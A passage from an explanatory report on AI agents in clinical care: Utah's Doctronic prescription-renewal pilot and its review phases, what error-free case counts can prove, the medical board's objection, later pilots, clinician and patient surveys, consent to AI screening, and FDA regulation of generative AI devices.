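The pilot covers about 190 drugs. According to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, it includes some drugs that usually call for blood tests, such as lisinopril. The office proposes requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinner apixaban and a recent blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring regular physician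 visits for patients who take prednisone long term.

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but, as the memo acknowledges, doesn't reliably show laboratory trends, blood pressure, new diagnoses or hospital discharge notes. If a hospital had stopped Adler's lisinopril last week because her kidneys were failing, the prescription might still look active, and the agent would miss the change unless she mentioned it.

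The office considered requiring access to the patient's full record, or a free telehealth visit, for renewal. It instead recommended encouraging patients to accept one or the other, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider and a strict rule could exclude the people who would benefit most. It also argued that ordinary practice is no better informed, since clinicians covering for a colleague often approve renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already issue an emergency refill from their dispensing record.

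This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the agent with an ideal doctor. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness. Emergency refills also usually cover 30 days, while the agent may renew prescriptions for 90.

Adler's own doctor may not learn of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where connected record systems can retrieve it. Some doctors limit refills so that patients have to come back for a check. The agreement requires a visit after a limited number of renewals, but that visit may come later than the doctor intended.

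#### How the review is meant to shrink

The agreement moves from prior review to retrospective review and then to sampling.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

Press accounts of the phases differ from the signed agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a 10% review sample for phase two. The agreement counts patients rather than decisions, across all drug classes combined, and requires a review of every renewal in phase two. The state can amend the plan in writing, so practice may have changed.

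How the 250 are counted matters because patients take some of the 190 drugs more often than others. The first 250 patients might include 60 on lisinopril and none on apixaban. Requiring 250 decisions per class would have guaranteed some experience with each class before the agent acted alone on it.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no score that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next phase and no deadline for the retrospective reviews. In an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing said that Doctronic must first show consistent safety and that phase-two reviews must come soon after the prescription. A delay of a few days would leave time to correct most blood pressure renewals but could be too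 long for a patient who is already bleeding on apixaban.

Phase one has lasted longer than the company expected. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians still reviewed every renewal and that Doctronic expected full automation soon. In August, Fierce Healthcare described the pilot as still in phase one. Neither the state nor the company appears to have announced phase two by December 2026, so it is unknown whether that phase had begun. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing, until late October, and could be extended once, by up to a year.

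At least until August, then, a system designed to act alone was in practice preparing staged orders for physicians.

#### The first five months

The state published results in May. The figures below, per 100 requests, come from percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026).

| | Requests |
|---|---:|
| Agent recommended renewal | 72 |
| First physician agreed | 65 or 66 |
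| First physician wanted more information | 6 or 7 |
| Agent escalated | 28 |
| Physician agreed | about 19 |
| Physician found it overcautious | about 9 |

A physician may want more information, such as a laboratory result, even when the renewal is right. A second physician reviewed these 6 or 7 cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97% of the cases where the agent recommended it, so neither supported it in about 2 of the 72.

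The first physicians' 91% agreement with the agent is a better figure than the 97%, because a second physician saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the agent. That check could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also seen the 65 or 66 cases the first physicians approved and questioned 9% of them, they would have raised doubts about another 6. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) led with the 97% and called the results very reasonable. The disagreement between physicians also shows that some of these decisions have no single right answer.

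A larger weakness of both figures is that the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent forgot to ask Adler about dizziness, or she didn't mention her hospital stay, the physician would see an unremarkable case and agree. The agreement rate measures how often physicians agreed with the agent's decisions given its own notes, but it is little evidence of whether those notes were complete. To test that, a clinician would have to interview some of the same patients without seeing the notes, much as the physicians in the Nigerian study examined patients themselves.

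The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance. The state has started an independent review. Press accounts of the results don't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate how precise the percentages are.

Even if the agent acted alone on every renewal it recommended, physicians would still see 28 of 100 patients. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If that removed only the 9 overcautious escalations, physicians would see 19. But a looser threshold would probably let through some of the 19 cases that did need a physician, and a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary video call. The state said it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

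About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the state's progress report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its agent and its physicians as no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. But a physician had approved every renewal, so the absence of reported serious incidents is evidence about the agent and its reviewers together. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

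The same report said there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because Doctronic would measure most outcomes in later phases. Faster renewals could help, since a patient who waits weeks for an appointment may stop taking a drug she needs. The office's May memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, but many people stop for reasons that a faster renewal wouldn't change, such as cost or side effects. The pilot would have to show that its patients miss fewer doses than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

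#### What a clean record proves

The phases assume that a run of cases without a serious error is a reason to reduce review. How strong a reason depends on the number of cases. If the agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is the value at which

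(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Cases with no serious error | Error rates ruled out |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 250 | Above about 1.2% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Above about 0.24% |

A perfect phase one would therefore still be compatible with a serious error in about 1 of every 84 cases. Perfect results through phase two would lower that limit to about 1 in 420, or 0.24%. The true rate could be far lower, but at that limit the agent would make 240 serious errors a year if it handled 100,000 renewals annually.

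These limits are also optimistic. The agent can wrongly approve a drug only when it recommends renewal, which it did in 72% of cases. If every patient made one request, 250 patients would yield 180 renewals and 1,250 would yield 900, which raises the limits to about 1.7% and 0.33%. Patients who return for a second or third drug add more decisions to the count, but if the agent makes a mistake about a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three wrong for the same reason.

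The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. In the experiment with the guideline-searching agent CORA, physicians reached the right answer in only 34% of the cases that the agent got wrong. If reviewers caught serious errors at that rate, finding none in 1,250 cases would rule out true error rates only above about 0.7%, instead of above 0.24%.

There is even less evidence for any single drug. Finding no serious errors in ten patients on a rarely used drug rules out only serious error rates above about 26%. Instead of relying on such counts, the state can remove rarely used drugs, as the memo proposed for flecainide, or keep prior review for them after the agent starts renewing more common drugs on its own.

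Sampling in phase three would be slow to reveal a problem. With 1,000 renewals a month and a serious error rate of 0.24%, the agent would make two or three serious errors a month. A physician who reviewed 5–10% of the renewals would wait about five to nine months on average to see the first one. Reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of the rest would make better use of the same physician hours.

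#### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because somebody has to check for side effects and interactions, adjust the dose and make sure the drug still works. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

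The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and added safeguards. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

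The reply gives a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's main concern, because phase two removes the safeguard the reply relies on. The board's argument also has a gap, because its letter compares the agent with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal, and many patients don't get that reassessment. The two sides could settle part of the disagreement by measuring how often a careful reassessment changes the prescription, both for patients whose prescriptions the agent would renew and for patients whose clinics renew without a visit.

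The dispute had some effect. The AI office set up a joint working group with the board, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor, and the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, had complained to ABC News that doctors had no say.

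#### Utah's later pilots

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the state has since extended the approach to renewing psychiatric prescriptions, under an agreement with a company called Legion. Legion's agent may not handle antipsychotics or controlled substances such as benzodiazepines. It must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania or severe side effects, who is pregnant, or who asks to deal with a person.

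Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more pilots that the state announced in October 2026. August AI will renew long-term medicines, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Unlike Doctronic's agent, Nolla Health's app can issue a first prescription. It scores acne severity from photographs of the patient's face and selects a treatment from a short list of creams and gels.

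Nolla's review shrinks after fewer patients than Doctronic's. According to HealthDay, physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then sample at least 10% each month. Even if physicians found no serious errors among the first 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The same result across Doctronic's 1,250 patients would rule out lower rates. Nolla's lighter review is reasonable because a wrong acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner can be fatal.

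The agreement with Nolla also corrects two problems with the first pilot. The company met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The company can also move to the next phase only if its prescriptions match the reviewing physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases and it misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who don't qualify for the drug and have to go straight to a physician.

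How strict the second condition is depends on how many patients have a hard stop. If 20 of the first 100 did, an app that missed one in ten hard stops would still pass about 12% of the time. If only five did, it would pass about 59% of the time. Regulators could make the test much stronger by adding simulated patients with known hard stops, without exposing anyone to a wrong prescription. They will need such efficient tests, since the State of Utah has asked in slides for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

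## Interviews and surveys of clinicians and patients

Utah's medical board could object to the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun. Researchers have asked patients and other clinicians in advance what they would accept from AI. The answers can show which uses people would resist and what burdens they foresee, but not whether an agent is safe or how people will behave once they have one.

### Marketed and actual autonomy

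For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025. Most were developers, researchers or physicians who work on healthcare AI. Nearly all said the systems they knew needed constant human oversight, and one researcher called them "0% autonomous". Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that companies market agents as capable of clinical reasoning on their own, but that in practice the agents provide "tightly bounded assistance".

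One participant described software that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. It cuts the work from 15 minutes per patient to five, but a clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Participants also thought agents worked well for billing, scheduling and getting insurers' approval, where mistakes rarely injure anyone, but an agent may do only part of such a job. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, involves nurses, doctors and administrators, so an agent that fills in the form leaves most of the work undone.

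The participants disagreed about what an agent is. Developers mentioned planning, memory and tool use, while clinicians tended to mean software that automates a fixed series of steps. A hospital that buys an "agent" therefore can't tell from the word how much the product will do on its own. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion lets everyone shift the blame, because developers can call their product just a tool and hospitals can point to the marketing. They want regulators to make companies disclose how much autonomy they designed a system to have and how much they advertise.

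The interview study's finding that no fully autonomous system exists in clinical care is too strong, because LumineticsCore has had permission to clear patients without a specialist since 2018. The participants may have been thinking of language models, and the participant list labels only two as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. The interviews are good evidence of what these 20 people had encountered, but not of which systems are on the market.

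Doctronic tells patients on its web page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal", but physicians were still approving every renewal in August 2026. The claim does little harm to patients who believe it, because they get more protection than they expect. The greater danger is that another state or a hospital will take the pilot's clean record as evidence of how an agent performs alone.

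The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board that a high rate of agreement between the agent and physicians doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe to use independently.

A product can also have more autonomy in practice than its maker describes. If a doctor has to sign 80 orders prepared by the software in one morning and approves them unread, the software is making the decisions.

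### Handing over tasks but keeping responsibility

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The participants were fairly willing to hand over scheduling, documentation and coordination to an AI agent, but more worried about tasks that involved risk or clinical judgement. They expected to remain responsible for whatever the agent did.

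Physicians mostly talked about answering for a bad outcome, while nurses talked more about having to notice and deal with mistakes. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by an AI system will complain to the staff, even if none of them made the decision.

Both groups also expected new work. One nurse, who imagined monitoring the system instead of doing the tasks herself, said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Another feared that she would never feel finished, because the agent would keep running after her shift.

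Checking and fixing an agent's work could use up most of the time it saves, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to arrange a referral and two minutes to check one that an agent has arranged, a saving of three minutes. If one referral in ten goes wrong and takes 20 minutes to fix, that adds an average of two minutes to each, so she saves only one.

The participants wanted written rules on which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and when a human must intervene. They also wanted to see what it had done and be able to overrule it. Mache and colleagues argue that clinicians can't reasonably take full responsibility for actions they can't observe, understand or interrupt, which is a strong argument against letting an agent work overnight while the doctor responsible for it is asleep.

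Most of these accounts are predictions, because few participants had worked with anything like an agent. They volunteered for the study, and the interviewer began by describing agentic AI to them, which may have shaped their answers. The interviews identify burdens that a hospital should measure, such as time spent checking an agent's output, but they don't show how large those burdens will be.

Physicians in China seem more willing to let AI prescribe. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* reports a survey of 2,708 physicians, of whom 78% were receptive to using such software and expected to do so within five years. 74% chose situations with standard guidelines as a place to start, and 55% chose decisions about whether to continue a current prescription, the task Utah gave to Doctronic. The paper concludes that these physicians widely accept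 prescribing software with "conditional" autonomy.

The two studies don't prove a difference between the countries, because the Chinese physicians answered a questionnaire about a type of product, while the German clinicians talked at length about their own working day. Heavy users of medical AI had about three times the odds of being optimistic about AI prescribing. The researchers attribute differences in optimism to experience with AI, but a survey can't establish that, because people who are already optimistic may use AI more.

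Patients also tend to want a doctor to answer for the result. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. Most thought AI would be useful and shorten waiting times, but half thought you can't trust a computer to make medical decisions.

### What patients would accept

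*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative survey, which asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imperfect options. The survey ran from 11 December 2024 to 1 January 2025. Respondents imagined going to a clinic with a rash and having AI make an initial diagnosis from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits, including the AI system's accuracy and whether a clinician was present, to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

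| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
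| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | 7.8 |

Improving the AI system from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, while having a clinician present added 18.4. A clinic that made this improvement but removed the clinician would therefore make the visit less attractive on average. These figures are averages over all the other features, and the researchers didn't estimate the effect of particular combinations.

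*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a survey that asked 524 US adults which arrangement they trusted most for a complex diagnosis. Of the respondents, 62.8% chose a physician working alone, 26.7% chose a physician who works alone first and then consults AI, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a physician checks.

That last arrangement is how prior review usually works, including in the guardrailed AMIE study. People could name only their favourite, so the 92% who didn't choose it might still accept it. But a hospital shouldn't assume that having a doctor check everything will reassure patients as much as having a doctor form her own opinion first.

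Acceptance also depends on what the software decides. In *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a survey of patients in Aachen, Germany, 87% favoured using AI in diagnostics and 55% in treatment decisions. Only 25% favoured using it to decide the order in which patients are seen, and 17% to select patients. A wrong diagnosis can be as dangerous as a wrong place in the queue, so medical risk alone doesn't explain these answers. Patients may object more when software ranks them against each other.

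*Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* questioned about 110 patients whose prostate cancer was being regularly monitored rather than treated. None would fully accept an AI recommendation to start treatment, and about three would fully accept one to stay on monitoring. Most would consider the recommendation and then consult a clinician or do their own research.

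No large patient survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included questions about an agent that prescribes drugs entirely by itself. The rash survey comes closest to covering AI that acts without a doctor, but it was limited to the initial diagnosis of a moderately risky condition.

### What people say and what they do

Patients may use AI screening in practice even when they say they would rather have a specialist examine them. In *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a small feasibility study, most patients said they would accept AI eye screening but would prefer that it only double-check a specialist's work. Yet in the trial with young people with diabetes, far more completed the AI examination at their clinic than went to a specialist when referred. The trial's participants had agreed to take part in research, so they may not be typical,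 but the difference suggests that convenience matters more to patients than questionnaire answers indicate.

Polls of the general public suggest a similar tension between growing wariness of AI in health care and some people's use of it in place of a doctor. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 42% of US adults were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024, based on an SSRS poll of 1,007 people in January 2026. Gallup found that 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of its advice.

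People also can't judge from a description whether an agent is safe. In the rash survey, the researchers told respondents how accurate the software was, which is information patients rarely have. The respondents preferred having a clinician present, but this isn't evidence that the clinician would catch the software's mistakes.

### Whether patients must be told

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. The share who thought a provider should tell them about using AI depended on the task.

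| AI is used to | Should tell patients |
|---|---:|
| Analyse scans | 81% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explain laboratory results | 80% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% |

The figure for refills may understate how much people want to know about an agent like Doctronic's. The question was about ordering refills from a pharmacy, which many people probably took to mean passing on a prescription that a doctor had already approved, but Doctronic's agent in Utah decides whether the patient should keep taking the drug.

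The main argument for telling patients that an AI agent was involved in their care is that consent covers how care is done as well as what is done. Telling them can also help fill gaps in the record. If Ruth Adler knows that an agent chose the date of her next CT from her record, she can mention the earlier scan she had abroad, which she has less reason to do if she assumes that a radiologist has considered her whole history.

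Notices about AI should be short and selective, because patients would soon ignore notices that appeared at every step, and hospitals already use plenty of software without announcing it. A general statement at registration is enough for an agent that books rooms. When an agent has shaped a diagnosis or treatment, Adler should be told what it did, whether a clinician has reviewed her own case, and how to reach one, none of which she would learn from "We use AI to improve your care."

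Giving patients more detail won't always help them. In the rash survey, people were no less willing to choose AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy patients than AI whose training data they knew nothing about. A patient with darker skin would learn more from hearing how often the software misdiagnoses people like her.

Telling patients about AI doesn't necessarily give them a choice about its use. In the Pew survey, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether providers used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. Only 16% said a provider had used it, while 46% didn't know, so many people couldn't have objected even if their clinic allowed them to.

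### Consent when there is no clinician to choose

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines this problem in sub-Saharan Africa. Brown and Yamoah use "autonomous agent" more broadly than most researchers, to include image classifiers whose results can take effect without a clinician's review. Their cases are tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that advise people by phone whether to seek care.

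In Tanzania, clinics can use a program called CAD4TB to read chest X-rays where no trained reader is available. In an early validation study there, the program gave a patient with tuberculosis a higher score than a patient without it about 84% of the time. Brown and Yamoah argue that patients don't learn that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. A patient with tuberculosis whom the program wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others.

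They propose three requirements. Patients should be told, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer analysed their data. Patients or a clinician should be able to have a person review the result before it takes effect. Patients should also get an explanation they can understand.

The paper is conceptual and includes no interviews with patients. Its account of what patients know relies partly on what validation studies and deployment documents leave out, but a health worker may have told patients things that nobody wrote down. Brown and Yamoah call for research on what patients understand.

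The strongest argument against banning the software until a human reader is available is that the alternative may be no care at all. Suppose a programme X-rays 1,000 people in a district without a radiologist, 20 of them have tuberculosis, and the software flags 18. Without the software, nobody would read the films and all 20 would remain undiagnosed. A ban would harm those 18 people to protect the two the software misses, who might have gone undiagnosed anyway.

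This is a good argument for using the software, but it doesn't justify failing to tell patients about it. A health worker can explain in a few sentences that a computer read the film, that it sometimes misses the disease, and that anyone whose cough persists should come back. The warning matters because a sick person who ignores her symptoms after an all-clear can end up worse off than if she had never been tested.

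The demand for human review is harder to meet, since clinics use the software because human readers are scarce. A clinic could save its few human readings for patients the software cleared but who still feel ill, or send those patients for a laboratory test. Where neither is possible, a patient can only accept the software's reading or go without one. Her consent still matters because she can refuse, but it carries less weight than it would if she could choose a doctor instead. The clinic then has a greater duty to check the software's results, since its patients can't protect themselves by going elsewhere.

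The same argument appears in Utah, with less force. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the May memo on Doctronic, notes that telehealth companies have for years refilled prescriptions for patients they don't follow over time and whose earlier records they usually lack. In KSL's *Poll*, 43% of Utahns said that they or a close relative had skipped treatment, cut back on medicines or delayed seeing a doctor in the past year because of cost.

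But lack of access doesn't explain most use of health AI. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* surveyed 1,343 US adults in early 2026 and found that about a third had turned to AI for health information. KFF reports that 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using it, and 18% gave not having a regular provider. For many of the others, it is fair to compare AI with the clinician they would otherwise have seen.

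Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point, so they have a better choice than someone at a clinic with no reader. A high fee or a long wait for the physician makes that choice worse. If Adler has two lisinopril tablets left and can't afford a consultation, she will probably accept the agent's renewal whatever the consent screen offers. The free telehealth visit that Utah's AI office considered would let her refuse the agent without running out of tablets.

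## What regulators and licensing law allow

A patient's consent alone doesn't make an agent's action lawful. Device law governs whether a company may sell software for a medical purpose, and licensing law governs who may diagnose patients, prescribe drugs or order scans. In the United States, the FDA enforces device law, while each state licenses its own doctors, nurses and pharmacists. A product can therefore have one authority's permission but not the other's. The FDA cleared UpDoc's dose calculator, and the product largely avoids the licensing question because a clinician sets each patient's plan. Utah has permitted Doctronic to renew prescriptions, but the state can't exempt it from federal law.

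### Decision support that US device law exempts

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
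- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose Ruth Adler's radiologist has signed a report describing a solid 7 mm nodule. An agent that reads the report, finds the matching guideline and shows both to her doctor could meet all four conditions. If the agent itself measures the nodule on the CT, it fails the condition on images, however well it explains its answer. If it sends the recommendation to Adler, it is no longer supporting a professional, and if it places the order, it is doing more than supporting a decision.

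The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to Arnold & Porter, it still matters under the guidance whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can review the basis for its advice.

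The change is sensible, because a vendor shouldn't have to show options that no doctor would choose. But the exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the recommendation, even if she doesn't. In the CORA experiment, physicians who had started with the right answer often gave it up when a cited source seemed to support the agent's wrong one. Exempt software that shows its sources could mislead a busy doctor in the same way, without the FDA having reviewed it first.

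### Testing software the way medicine tests clinicians

Software outside the exemption generally needs FDA review unless it poses little risk. Such a review is hard to design for a program that accepts any question and may answer it differently each time. The August 2026 discussion paper with the risk grid described earlier suggests some approaches. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, sets no expectations about evidence, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to use these approaches.

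The FDA is considering evaluating generative AI in stages similar to those used for doctors. Medical schools can't test a student on every patient she might meet, so they examine her knowledge and supervise her early practice, and a licensing board can reassess her later. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) likens the benchmark tests for AI to board exams, and the "clinical confirmation" that follows them to supervised practice.

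Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks could cover. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency, and four concern clinical skill, such as adjusting a dose for weak kidneys. Two more concern whether the results hold when testers reword a question or change the patient's dialect. The FDA would expect the people grading the answers to be independent of the company, and it would accept a language model as a grader if it were independent too. Independence from the company may not be enough, because a grader can still make the same mistakes as the product. Ghafouri's six language-model judges tended to miss the same errors.

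The tenth area applies only to agents and includes the human checkpoint before an irreversible action. Adler's agent would need a checkpoint before sending a message about cancer but not before booking a CT, which staff can cancel. Marking her follow-up as complete would be harder to classify. Staff could reverse it with one click, but nobody would know they needed to. A test based only on whether staff can undo an action would let the agent close her case on its own.

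Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents and that some agents may not be medical devices. The agency asks whether long chains of actions, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation.

The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions about heart attacks will recognise an obvious one, but a language model may pass the hard questions and fail an easy one that a patient words unusually. A blind spot in software also affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. The company that supplies the underlying model can also change it after the exam. The FDA has suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite, but it acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive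 to disclose".

The agency also has to choose a pass mark. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". A device that matched the median clinician would help a patient who has no doctor, but could provide worse care for one who would otherwise see a specialist. Lenz points out that the paper also doesn't explain how a manufacturer should derive its pass marks from the product's design requirements.

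#### Five ways to confirm the results

A benchmark may not predict how software performs in a clinic, so the FDA lists five ways to confirm the results, from least to most rigorous. The gaps in the table matter for an agent like Adler's.

| Method | What happens | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software works on inputs from past patients | How patients respond to its messages |
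| Shadow deployment | It runs in a working clinic, but staff don't see its outputs | What happens when somebody acts on them |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to it | Confused or forgetful patients outside the script |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its work on real cases | Facts that the software never collected |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients whose care it affects | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

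The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. Skipping one is reasonable for software that drafts a report for a radiologist to sign. An agent that messages patients or orders scans without prior review should be tested in one, because only a prospective study shows how its actions affect patients.

### Less proof before sale, more checking after it

The most contested idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. Crowell describes three kinds of monitoring. The company could rerun the benchmarks, clinicians could review a sample of real cases, and software could check for changes in the patients, the data or the model. Rerunning a benchmark would detect changes in the model but not in the patients. A sample review can find any kind of mistake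 that is common enough to appear in the sample.

Innolitics, which helps companies build and clear such devices, argues strongly for the trade. It says that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues after launch and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics had already proposed this trade at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024.

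Leaving too much testing until after an agent is sold can expose patients to errors that earlier tests would have caught. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of cases. Testing it on 600 stored cases would almost certainly reveal at least one such error without harming any patient. If the company sells the agent first, hospitals use it on 20,000 patients a month and clinicians check 200 of those cases, the clinicians have an 87% chance of seeing an error in the first month. By the end of that month, the agent will have made serious errors in about 200 patients' cases.

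Monitoring is still essential for catching faults that arise after sale, such as those that a new scanner or a changed model introduces, but it is a poor substitute for finding existing faults before sale. If regulators accept less testing before sale in exchange for monitoring, it would be better to limit how many patients a new product may treat until the monitoring has produced results. Even then, a missed lung cancer might not come to light for a year or more, when hospitals may already be using a newer model.

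Lenz reports that earlier FDA guidance allowed data gathered after sale to fill some gaps, but that her firm has found the agency reluctant to accept this. She thinks the testing before sale fits existing procedures, but the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

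### Responses to the discussion paper

Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. One dispute is over who should do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health-care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider the companies best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

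This is right about testing the product, but it can't cover all the monitoring. Only Adler's hospital knows whether she came back for her scan and what it showed, so the manufacturer can't count missed cancers unless the hospital shares that information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports grading risk by independence and consequences, but asks the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software outside the legal definition.

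The AMA's response to the paper called for oversight based on risk. On 13 October, the association published its own framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Its main principle, quoted by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." A hospital would define the agent's task, examine the evidence and the consequences of failure, decide what the agent may do and under what oversight, and name who is accountable. It would review the evidence and permissions regularly, so an agent could gain or lose authority.

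The framework is not binding, and according to Kallur's summary it lists questions for hospitals to ask but sets no pass marks. A hospital that wants to drop prior review could therefore claim to follow the framework after 100 cases without a serious error, even though that result is compatible with a serious error in about 3% of cases.

Formal rules may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It began approving plans for future software changes, like the one it later approved for UpDoc, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

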